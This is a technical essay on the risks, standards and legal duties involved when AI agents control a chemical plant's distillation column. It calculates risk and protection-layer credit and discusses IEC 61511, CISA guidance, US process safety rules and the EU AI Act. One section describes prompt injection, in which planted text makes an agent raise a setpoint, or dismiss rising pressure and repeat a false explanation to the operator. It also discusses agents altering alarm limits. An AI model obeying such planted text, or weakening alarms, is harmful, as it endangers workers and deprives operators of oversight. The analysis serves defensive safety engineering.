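Under the British guidance, an accident that would kill one person is broadly acceptable if its frequency is below 10⁻⁵ a year. Between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, the company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. For two to ten deaths, that duty starts at 10⁻⁶. According to Kenexis, the United States has no national numerical limits, so American companies set their own.

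### The agent as a cause of upsets

If an agent's mistakes raise the number of upsets to one a year, the same calculation gives 10⁻⁴ accidents a year. The trip and the relief valve work as well as before, but the risk is ten times higher and is now at the top of the British range.

To find out how this could happen, a HAZOP team can apply its usual questions to the agent's outputs.

| Failure | Example on the column | Effect on the calculation |
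|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The agent raises the temperature setpoint while the condenser is losing cooling | More upsets |
| Omitted action | The agent leaves the heat on after a cooling failure | One layer fewer, if the plant relied on the agent to respond |
| Frozen output | The agent stops after raising the feed and before raising the cooling | More upsets, unless the timeout and fallback work |
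| Repeated needless moves | The agent keeps adjusting a column that would have settled | More upsets, from a cause that is hard to trace |

An agent's failure to act is easy to overlook because the agent did not start the upset. An existing risk analysis may count an operator's response to an alarm, such as cutting the steam, as a protection layer. If operators gradually leave that job to the agent, the plant loses that layer even though nobody has changed the analysis.

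HAZOP teams usually examine one deviation at a time. This is a poor way to find failures like the one on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, where a series of moves, each acceptable on its own, emptied a vessel. The team should also ask what would happen if the agent kept making its largest permitted move in the same direction all day.

Estimating how often an agent causes an upset is harder. Engineers give equipment a failure rate per year. For a human task, engineers following the British guidance multiply the number of times a person does it each year by the probability of an error, so a weekly task with a 1% error probability produces 0.52 errors a year. The method for human tasks suits an agent that makes separate decisions. An agent that makes one decision every 15 minutes makes 35,040 a year. If one in 1,000 is dangerous and the validator stops 99% of those, about 0.35 dangerous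 actions a year still reach the column.

To keep that number below 0.1, no more than one decision in 350,000 can be both dangerous and accepted. An agent that makes only 20 decisions a year, after other software has detected a fault, could meet the same target if one in 200 were dangerous and accepted. Asking the agent less often can therefore reduce the risk as much as using a far better model.

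These error probabilities are invented, and a real analysis needs evidence for the ones it uses. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes problems with such evidence in British fuel-storage studies. Some studies assumed that operators make one error in 1,000 tasks, a rate that human-factors specialists at Britain's safety regulator consider very low. One engineer did not know where the company's error probabilities had come from, only that the company had always used them. Analysts could easily trust an agent's error probabilities without evidence too, if someone copied them from a vendor's presentation.

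### Shared sensors and alterable alarms

Suppose the column's pressure controller and its high-pressure trip use the same sensor, and the sensor sticks at a low reading. The controller reduces the cooling to raise the pressure, so the real pressure climbs. The trip receives the same low reading and does nothing, which leaves only the relief valve to protect the column.

Chambers and Pearson use a dangerous failure rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour for a level sensor in one example, or about 0.03 a year. With that rate for the pressure sensor, the accident frequency from this cause alone is

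0.03 × 1 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year

This is 30 times the original figure, even without any AI. An agent that reads the same sensor makes the situation worse, because it would receive a low pressure reading and might add heat. As with the false level reading at Texas City, a validator or a person relying on the same sensor would not catch the mistake, and the British guidance gives no credit for such a check.

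An alarm can lose its independence in a less visible way if the agent can change alarm limits to reduce nuisance alarms. To compensate for the agent's extra upsets, the plant might take credit for an alarm that warns the operator before the trip. If the operator fails to prevent one upset in ten, the frequency returns from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. But an agent that misreads a rising pressure as harmless may both leave the heat on and raise the alarm limit. The alarm is then almost certain to fail, and the frequency goes back to 10⁻⁴.

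| Case | Upsets a year | Probability that all layers fail | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original column | 0.1 | 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Agent causes more upsets | 1 | 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Agent, with an independent alarm | 1 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Agent, with an alarm it can alter | 1 | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ |
| No agent, control and trip share a sensor | 0.03, from the sensor | 1 × 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

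An agent can affect an alarm layer even if it has no access to the alarm limits. The British guidance divides the layer into a sensor, an annunciator that alerts the operator, the operator, and the valve or pump they use. An agent affects the sensor if it replaces a suspect reading with a calculated one, and the annunciator if it groups alarms and shows the operator a summary. If either of these functions can go wrong together with the agent's control decisions, the plant should not count the alarm as a separate layer.

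### What IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim

IEC 61511 calls the ordinary control system the basic process control system. In the British guidance, this includes the sensors, controllers and valves, the alarms that run through the system, and the operators who take part in normal control. An agent that changes setpoints through the DCS most naturally belongs to this system too.

Under clause 8.2.2 of the 2016 edition, a plant may not assume that this system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which engineers round to 0.1 a year. The limit covers the whole control function. Chambers and Pearson show how a sensor, a controller and a valve can each have a failure rate below the limit while their combined rate is exactly 10⁻⁵ an hour. If an agent then adds 0.1 dangerous failures a year, the total is 0.2 and the accident frequency doubles.

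Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis and a long-standing member of the US committee for such standards, admits that the limit is pessimistic. At that rate, a plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, more than most engineers see. But plants often change ordinary loops, or leave them in manual, without a formal review. Anyone who wants to claim better performance has to design and manage the loop under the standard's rules for safety systems. Marszal's argument applies even more strongly to a language-model agent, because editing a sentence in its instructions can change its behaviour.

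If tests suggest that an agent causes an upset every month, the analysis has to use a frequency of 12 a year rather than the limit of 0.1.

Kenexis also explains how far the control system can count as protection:

- **Clause 9.3.2:** a protection layer in the control system can reduce the risk by a factor of 10 at most.
- **Clause 9.3.4:** if the control system caused the upset, the plant can count only one such layer. Otherwise it can count two.
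- **Clause 9.3.5:** each layer has to be separate enough from the cause, and from the other layers, to deliver the reduction claimed for it.
- **Clause 9.4:** engineers have to assess whether a common cause could disable several layers, or a layer and the control system, at once.

If an agent in the DCS causes an upset, the plant can therefore count either a DCS alarm or an automatic DCS action as a protection layer, but not both. In Marszal's view, two functions can share the central processor if they have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves. Together they could then reduce the risk by a factor of 100, but adding a third function could not raise that factor to 1,000. For example, if the shared processor fails on 0.2% of demands, the layers that depend on it cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of 500, however many there are. A backup processor does not solve this,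 because it shares parts and software with the main one and takes over only if the system detects the fault.

Separate equipment can fail for the same reason. Deposits from a dirty process can plug the connections of two pressure sensors, even if each has its own, and can also block the relief valve.

Under the British guidance, a protection layer must detect the approaching danger, decide what to do, and bring the process under control. A validator only rejects bad requests and can do nothing about a stuck valve, so it is more accurate to treat it as a check that lowers the agent's error rate, subject to the limit in clause 8.2.2. The guidance gives no separate credit to written procedures either, since a procedure cannot detect a hazard or close a valve.

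An agent could in principle count as a protection layer, for example by detecting a cooling-water pump failure with its own sensor and cutting the heat. To support even a tenfold risk reduction with 95% confidence, it would have to succeed in 29 independent tests in a row, because an agent that fails one time in ten would pass all 29 with a probability of just under 0.05 (0.9²⁹). The tests would have to resemble real failures, and the plant would have to repeat them whenever the agent changed. A few lines of fixed logic could do the same job with much less effort.

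### AI inside a safety function

Standards bodies have begun to address AI directly. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, offers guidance on AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

On the column, AI would be part of a safety function if a trained model decided when to close the steam valve in an emergency. The model's probability of failure would then be one of the failure probabilities, p, in the calculation. Supporting a p of 0.01 would take about 300 independent demands without a failure. For a conventional trip, an engineer can make the equivalent case from known failure rates and regular tests of its sensor, logic and valve.

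ISO/IEC also warns that a model is wrong about important situations that its training data did not cover. A plant has few records of the emergencies in which a trip matters. ISO/IEC adds that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

A virtual operator is much easier to justify when a conventional trip protects the unit. The agent may make mistakes fairly often, as long as the analysis counts them and the trip works. But engineers still have to check that the trip can handle everything the agent could do. Suppose the illustrative column's steam valve takes a minute to close. If the column is heating at 0.5 °C a minute, it warms by half a degree while the valve closes. If an agent could make it heat at 10 °C a minute, it would warm by 10 °C, which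 is more than the 8 °C margin below the design temperature. The ramp limit in the DCS normally prevents such fast heating, but the trip has to work when the DCS has failed.

An agent can also cause accidents that the existing trips were not designed to stop. Those trips protect against the causes that an earlier team identified, and an agent may run the unit in ways that no operator has tried.

ISO/IEC is developing TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which would add requirements. In May 2024 the specification was a single working draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. It now has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. The examples, in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, were a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. DIN, the German standards body,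 describes the Part 1 requirements on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*, as an addition to the applicable functional safety standards, so they would not replace IEC 61511. ISO/IEC does not appear to have published any of the parts by early December 2026.

The British standards body BSI reports that AI and functional safety specialists are writing the series together. They do not all agree on how far it should reach. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, wrote that some people want only light rules for risk reduction below SIL 1. SIL 1, the lowest of the safety integrity levels used to grade safety functions, begins where a function reduces risk by more than a factor of 10. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, thought even systems below that level should have managed requirements, controlled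 versions and solid proof that the concept works. This position is more sensible for virtual operators because much of the protection around them will fall below SIL 1.

Kindermann also saw a risk in leaving AI out of safety systems. Engineers might at present have to explain why they used it, but one day they might have to explain an accident that AI would have prevented.

### What operating hours prove

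A plant may prefer to rely on experience, since an agent that has run for years without trouble seems safe. The mathematics of rare events shows how much such a record is worth. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in time T is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

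The ENEOS agent's first continuous run lasted 840 hours. If it had no dangerous failures in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on its dangerous failure rate is 3/840, or about 0.0036 an hour, which is about 31 a year. After four years of operation without one, the bound is 0.75 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the operating record alone is not enough to establish that.

With the column's two protection layers, 0.75 upsets a year would mean 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year. Four years without a failure are therefore barely enough to distinguish a safe agent from the one that raised the column's risk tenfold. A single unit would have to run for 30 years without a failure to support a rate of 0.1 upsets a year, and for 300,000 years to show directly that accidents happen no more than 10⁻⁵ times a year. Because nobody can observe an accident rate that low, engineers have to calculate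 it from tests of the separate layers, which is why the layers' independence matters so much.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays constant, so the agent, its instructions and the plant do not change in ways that matter.
- The plant would have noticed and recorded every dangerous failure.
- Only hours with the agent in control count, and they include rough conditions as well as calm ones.
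- Future feeds, seasons and faults resemble past ones.

The record at ENEOS probably does not fully meet the first of these, because the plant may have used more than one version of the model. Shutdowns also reduce the operating hours.

Running the same agent on ten similar units would produce 30 unit-years of operation in three years. This helps with faults that occur independently in each unit, such as a failed network card. It helps less with a flaw in the model, because all ten copies would make the same mistake in the same rare situation, and that situation may not have occurred on any unit yet.

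Under IEC 61511, a plant could not claim fewer than 0.1 failures a year for an ordinary control system. The British guidance rules out such a claim even if the system has a long record that suggests a lower rate.

### The claims in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For the column, the top claim might be that overpressure accidents will happen no more than 2 × 10⁻⁵ times a year. This figure allows for 0.1 upsets a year from the ordinary controls and 0.1 from the agent. If the plant's limit is 10⁻⁵, the plant has to halve this rate, for example by testing the trip more often.

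| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent causes at most 0.1 upsets a year | Simulated faults, months of live proposals, validator tests | Repeated upsets in service |
| The agent cannot affect any layer the plant takes credit for | Wiring and access lists; attempts to change alarms and trips from the agent's account | One successful attempt |
| The trip and relief valve can handle the agent's worst moves | Calculations of heating rate and pressure; trip tests | A faster ramp or wider clamp |
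| The plant can take control away from the agent | Tests of the timeout, off switch and fallback; operator drills | A failed test or drill |

The third column is worth the effort because a safety case can become a collection of favourable results. If engineers write down in advance what would refute each claim, they will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and could help organise this evidence. Tests of the AI alone would not be enough. For any deployment, Misra and colleagues also call for a site-specific safety review, validated plant models and procedures, operator training, and approval by someone accountable for the decision.

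### Staged tests and fault injection

Testing can follow roughly the same stages as at Yokkaichi. The agent first runs in a simulator, then proposes changes using live data but without write access, then makes changes that operators approve, and finally acts in closed loop within narrow limits. Before each stage, the plant should decide what result would justify moving to the next.

In 90 days of the stage without write access, an agent that decides every 15 minutes makes 8,640 proposals. If experts find none of them dangerous, the upper bound is about one dangerous proposal in 2,900. The limit for the column is one in 350,000, so the validator would have to stop at least 99.2% of the dangerous ones. To demonstrate this at 95% confidence, it would have to stop about 360 varied dangerous proposals without a miss, many more than the 43 that Schall used. The calculation also treats the proposals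 as independent, but an agent watching a steady column makes almost the same decision all day. Ninety days without a dangerous proposal would therefore be much weaker evidence than the bound suggests.

Fault injection fills the gap by deliberately creating rare situations. In their simulated plant, Vyas and Mercangöz stop the running feed, reflux or distillate pump and leave the spare available. They also reduce the condenser's cooling effectiveness to 0.2 and drain 100 kilomoles an hour from the reflux drum.

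The plant should inject faults into the agent's own inputs and outputs too. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) provides a useful way to organise these tests. It divides an agent system into layers, such as sensing, data, decisions and actuation, and assigns each layer failure modes that include corruption, delay, omission and replay. A failure path is an ordered list of layers and modes. On the column, one path might be

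(sensing, replay) → (decision, corruption) → (actuation, corruption)

If an agent receives yesterday's readings as current data, it may conclude that the column is too cold and raise the setpoint. This fault is harder to detect than a frozen signal because the old values keep changing plausibly, so a simple timeout does not catch it. Testing complete paths shows which safeguard stops each fault. If only the trip stops a fault, the earlier safeguards have a weakness, even though the trip would have protected the column.

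### Monitoring and retesting

Once the agent is in service, the plant can compare the agent's record with the safety case. If the agent causes 0.1 upsets a year, as claimed, the probability of at least one upset in a given year is about 10%, and the probability of two or more is about 0.5%. The plant should therefore investigate after one upset. If there are two in a year, the claim is probably wrong, and the plant should withdraw the agent's write authority until it finds the cause.

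Upsets are rare, so the plant also needs earlier signs of trouble. A rise in validator rejections, operator overrides or alarms after the agent's moves may show that the agent no longer suits the column. The plant needs to track the number of decisions too, because shortening the interval between them from 15 minutes to five triples that number and, at the same error rate, triples the number of upsets.

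A change to the model, its instructions or the software around it can invalidate earlier results, so the count of failure-free hours should restart from zero unless engineers can show that the change does not affect the agent's decisions. This is difficult to show when the agent uses a language model. Replaying recorded faults on each new version reduces the work of retesting, but a fixed set of tests gradually loses value if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes.

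Changes to the plant need the same care, whether or not the law requires a review. A new pump may alter how fast the column heats, and a new trip setting changes the limits the agent must respect. Vyas and colleagues expect the main cost of deployment to be collecting such information for the agent, including piping diagrams, interlock lists, operating envelopes and catalogues of faults. They describe this as a one-time cost for each plant, which is too optimistic for a unit that changes every few years. Each modification can make the agent's information and the safety case out of date, and people still have to check the safety-critical parts by hand.

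## Security guidance and legal duties

The risk calculation for the illustrative column treats an agent's dangerous actions as errors that occur at some average rate. That assumption doesn't hold for deliberate attacks. An intruder who wants to cause an upset can wait until the trip is out of service for testing, then use one stolen password to change both a setpoint and the alarm that would have revealed the change. A plant therefore has to secure an agent as well as test it. The plant also has legal duties, which apply whether or not an upset was deliberate.

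### What the security agencies recommend

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, and it wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following the guidance is voluntary. It has four principles:

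1. Understand the risks of AI, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn.
2. Decide whether AI suits the task better than established technology, and manage the data, vendors and integration problems that come with it.
3. Set up governance, testing and clear responsibilities.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because they can produce plausible but false information. CISA adds that plants typically use predictive machine-learning models close to the equipment and language models in business networks, possibly on data exported from the plant.

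The guidance does not define "safety decision". Raising the column's temperature setpoint from 150.0 to 150.8 °C hardly counts as one, but ordering a shutdown does, and Alhazmi's agents could order one. Choosing to keep running while the pressure rises is also a safety decision, even if the log records it as "no action". A plant can follow the guidance and still let a language model recommend a shutdown, as long as neither the trip nor the operator ever waits for the recommendation.

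CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop because of safety concerns and delays, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Advice to "limit" such control doesn't rule out a narrow closed loop like the one at ENEOS, but the guidance gives no test for how narrow the loop must be.

CISA advises plants to set performance and safety thresholds at which they return to ordinary automation or manual control, and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace the AI. It also tells them to ask whether a vendor's product can run on site without a continuous internet connection, and to insist on being able to disable its AI features.

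### How text and data can mislead an agent

A language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data because it receives both as text. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in the data for the model to follow. CISA lists prompt injection as an AI-specific risk but says little about how to prevent it.

If an attacker plants a sentence in a document in the column's index claiming that the temperature sensor reads 3 °C high and that any AI should compensate, the agent may raise the setpoint. This would waste steam and might speed up corrosion, but the clamp would still limit the setpoint to 152 °C, just as it would if the agent had made an unprompted error.

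Filtering out suspicious text helps less, because a harmful instruction can look like normal plant language. For example, "Ignore the low-level alarm during the test" could be a sensible note or one inserted by an attacker, depending on whether there is a test.

Limiting the agent's write authority also does not prevent it from failing to act. Planted text could cause the agent to treat a rising pressure as a known instrument fault, take no action and repeat the false explanation to the operator. Alarms should therefore reach the operator directly from the DCS, not only through the agent's summary.

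A trained policy that reads no text is immune to prompt injection, but false numbers can still cause it to take wrong actions. If someone alters only the agent's copy of the temperature, the DCS still has the true reading, and a validator connected directly to the DCS can detect the mismatch. The validator would not detect a falsified sensor, because the DCS would receive the same false reading. It would have missed the false level reading at Texas City for the same reason.

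### What separation costs a closed-loop agent

CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out of its control network and gives outside systems no persistent inbound access. This works for an agent that only advises, because a person can read its recommendation and enter the change. It doesn't work for a closed-loop agent outside the network, which has to send commands to the DCS.

The plant can solve this by running the agent inside the control network. The Big West refinery did something similar when it kept its on-site controller disconnected from the cloud system used for training. The extra cost is modest for a small trained policy, but a language model needs much more computing hardware, so the plant may have to accept a smaller model than it could rent.

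Alternatively, the plant can open a return channel that carries only a tag and a number, such as "temperature setpoint, 150.8", to a validator on the plant's side. Free text and files can't pass through it, but an attacker could still try to get in that way, and every network failure will disconnect the agent and start the fallback.

| Measure | What it prevents or provides | Cost to a closed-loop agent |
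|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Stops an intruder in the office network from reaching the controllers directly | Local hardware, or a slower and less dependable link; updates by hand |
| Strict one-way data flow | Stops outside systems from sending commands | The agent has to run inside the network or only advise |
| Least privilege | Limits what a deceived agent or a stolen account can do | Less information for diagnosis; a new permission for every new task |
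| Logging | Gives investigators a record of each decision | Storage of everything that shaped the decision, and staff time to review it |

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its task requires. The agent on the column needs its own account, which can write one tag but cannot edit the clamp, the validator's rules or the log. Deciding what the agent may read is harder. Maintenance records might reveal that pump B contains water, but every additional document could also contain planted text. One compromise is to use two agents, one that reads widely and advises people, and another that has write authority but receives only measurements and approved procedures.

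CISA wants plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI components under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. These logs need little storage: an agent that makes 35,040 decisions a year and records 20 kilobytes for each would fill about 0.7 gigabytes. Reconstructing a decision is harder, because the result depends on the model version, the instructions, the documents retrieved and often a random element. If a hosting company retires that model version, nobody can run it again. The log can also become a security problem if the agent reads it, because any planted text recorded there will be fed back to the agent at its next decision.

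### Duties under the US process safety rule

In the United States, the main workplace rule for preventing chemical disasters is *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers processes that contain listed toxic or reactive chemicals above set quantities, such as 1,500 pounds (680 kg) of chlorine, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or highly flammable liquid in one location. A distillation column and its drums can easily hold that much.

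The rule does not mention AI. It places its duties on the employer, and several of them bear directly on a virtual operator.

| Duty | What the employer must do | Consequence for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information | Document safe upper and lower limits and evaluate the consequences of deviations | Engineers have a documented basis for its write authority |
| Hazard analysis | Use a team that includes someone with experience of the process; revalidate at least every five years | The team should examine the agent's failures along with those of other controls |
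| Operating procedures | Cover each operating phase, the limits and the response to deviations | The procedures should state when the agent may act and how to take over |
| Training | Train operators before they run a process and at least every three years afterwards | Operators need to know what the agent can change |
| Incident investigation | Begin within 48 hours of an incident that caused, or could have caused, a catastrophic release | The plant has to preserve the agent's logs immediately |

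The section on procedures also requires employers to assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. An agent may be able to order a shutdown, but the most natural reading of this requirement is that an agent cannot replace the person responsible for doing so. A plant that removed its last qualified operator from a covered unit would have trouble complying, however reliable the agent was.

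The rule exempts remote facilities that employees visit only periodically, provided nobody is permanently stationed there and the site is far from other buildings, processes and people. Oddly, if AI allowed a company to remove the operators from an isolated site, the rule could also stop applying there. An automated unit in the middle of a refinery would not qualify for the exemption.

### When an update counts as a change

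Management of change requirements apply to any change in a covered process's technology, equipment or procedures, except a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Before making a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time needed and who must authorise it. Affected employees must be trained before the changed process starts up.

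Engineers can specify a pump's flow, pressure and materials, but a language model has no comparable specification. If the plant wrote one consisting of 200 recorded faults that every version must handle acceptably, a new version could pass all 200 and still, at 95% confidence, mishandle up to 1.5% of similar faults. It is therefore hard to argue that a new model version is a replacement in kind. An appendix to the Code of Federal Regulations lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes. This guidance adds no requirements, but it is a good indication of how to read the rule.

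A new prompt should also count as a change. On Rosenthal's simulated column, one clarifying instruction stopped the agent from drifting off specification. A prompt edit with that much effect can also ruin control, and it may alter how the agent applies an operating procedure even if the procedure itself is unchanged.

Whether widening a permitted range requires review is more debatable. Suppose engineers raise the column's clamp from 152 to 154 °C, still below the alarm and the safe operating limit. According to the appendix, operators need flexibility within established limits, and only operation outside them requires review. But the clamp is part of the control program, and if the temperature rises at 0.5 °C a minute, the new setting would also cut the time between the clamp and the alarm from six minutes to two. If the hazard analysis relied on the old clamp, the plant should review the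 new one as a change.

An ordinary setpoint move within the clamp is not a change in this sense, because operators could not run the unit if every such move counted as one. Switching the agent off is not a change either, if the procedures already cover manual operation.

Updates that the plant does not control are a bigger problem. If a vendor replaces a hosted model, the plant cannot review the change beforehand unless it has a fixed version or a contract that lets it test and refuse updates. An agent that keeps learning during operation raises the same problem every time its policy changes. CISA recommends regularly refining models with new data. To follow both this guidance and the rule, a plant would collect data while keeping the model fixed, then review each update before installing it.

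A full review of every wording change would discourage improvements and tempt engineers to bypass the process. The rule sets out what to consider but does not require the same effort for every change. A plant could reasonably approve a standard test for small prompt edits in advance and reserve full team review for new models, new tags and wider ranges.

### Seveso III and the chemical site

In the EU, the Seveso III Directive regulates sites with dangerous substances, while the AI Act regulates AI systems. A company running a plant has to check separately whether each applies.

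Seveso III, adopted in 2012, covers sites that hold more than specified quantities of dangerous substances. For liquefied flammable gases, the lower tier begins at 50 tonnes and the upper tier at 200. The site's operator, meaning the company, must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authorities. Upper-tier sites must also prepare a safety report and review it at least every five years. The required safety management covers procedures, training and changes, much as the US rule does.

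Before making a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the company must review its safety documents and inform the authority of any updates. The directive has no provisions specific to AI, so whether adding an agent counts as such a modification depends on what the agent can do. An adviser that recommends small steam savings probably would not count, but an agent that raised the column's accident frequency tenfold, as in the earlier risk calculation, clearly would.

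### When the AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI, which needs risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. It does not become high-risk just because it runs at a site that holds dangerous chemicals, since Seveso III, which covers such sites, is not among the product laws that the Act lists.

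The original AI Act limits the critical-infrastructure category to safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024). It does not list chemical production. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), draft guidelines also require that a government has designated the organisation using the AI as a "critical entity". A refinery designated for its role in oil supply would still not qualify on that ground, because the Act does not list oil. A chemical site that also supplies a town's heating might qualify, but only for AI used as a safety component in that supply.

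In one example on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, AI that detects anomalies in an electricity grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown procedures. In another, an anomaly detector is not high-risk because it only flags patterns for a human operator to check. An alarm assistant in a control room could plausibly fit either description.

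A virtual operator is more likely to fall under the product category. This category covers AI that is a safety component of a product under EU laws such as those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, if the product requires a third-party safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, which is a safety component because its purpose is protection.

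An agent that only saves steam is a harder case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. The vendor of a column agent could argue that an independent trip prevents the danger. But the Commission's draft, written before the amendment became law, describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, and more frequent upsets increase the accident rate even when the trip works as designed.

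It is also unclear when an agent is part of a product. The Commission's draft says that a software add-on or remote service can qualify. However, the EU's pressure equipment law covers vessels and assemblies as manufacturers supply them. It excludes the assembly of equipment on site under the responsibility of a user who is not the manufacturer, as in industrial installations. An agent sold with a packaged reactor is easy to classify, but one that a refinery connects to a DCS controlling fifty vessels from different suppliers may not be a component of any of them.

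There is time to settle these questions before the high-risk rules apply. The current dates are 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and other listed uses, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery, which can include a packaged compressor, is regulated differently. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the machinery law itself.

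An AI system put on the market before the new requirements take effect for systems of its kind can stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside an agent could therefore bring the whole system under the high-risk rules, although the European Union has not defined how large a change has to be. A vendor might keep an old model in service to avoid a new assessment, even if a newer one made fewer mistakes.

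Companies that provide or use AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not those systems are classified as high-risk. The amended Act does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Who answers for an agent's action

None of these laws allows a company to pass its duties to the software. Under the US process safety rule, the employer remains responsible even if a vendor supplied the agent and a board operator approved its request.

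The vendor's position under the US rule is less clear. The rule's section on contractors covers maintenance, repair and specialty work "on or adjacent to" a covered process. A company that updates an agent from another continent does not obviously fit that description, even though it can affect the process more than a contractor standing beside it.

The AI Act sets separate duties for the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) and the company that uses it. A plant that builds its own high-risk agent from a general model is both provider and user. It then needs a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access required to comply. If the plant converts a finished AI system to high-risk use, the original provider must normally share its documentation and known failure modes. The original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly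 specified that its system should not be converted to high-risk use. The plant could then become responsible for a system it cannot adequately document.

A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A worker injured in an accident could seek compensation from the manufacturer of a defective agent without proving negligence. The directive does not cover property used only for business, so responsibility for a wrecked column would depend largely on contracts and national law. In the United States, similar claims would depend on state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

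A court would probably want to know who chose the model version, who wrote the agent's instructions, who set the clamp and who approved the final request. Four people at three companies could have made these decisions. If the plant has not recorded them, it will struggle to show that anyone else shares the blame.
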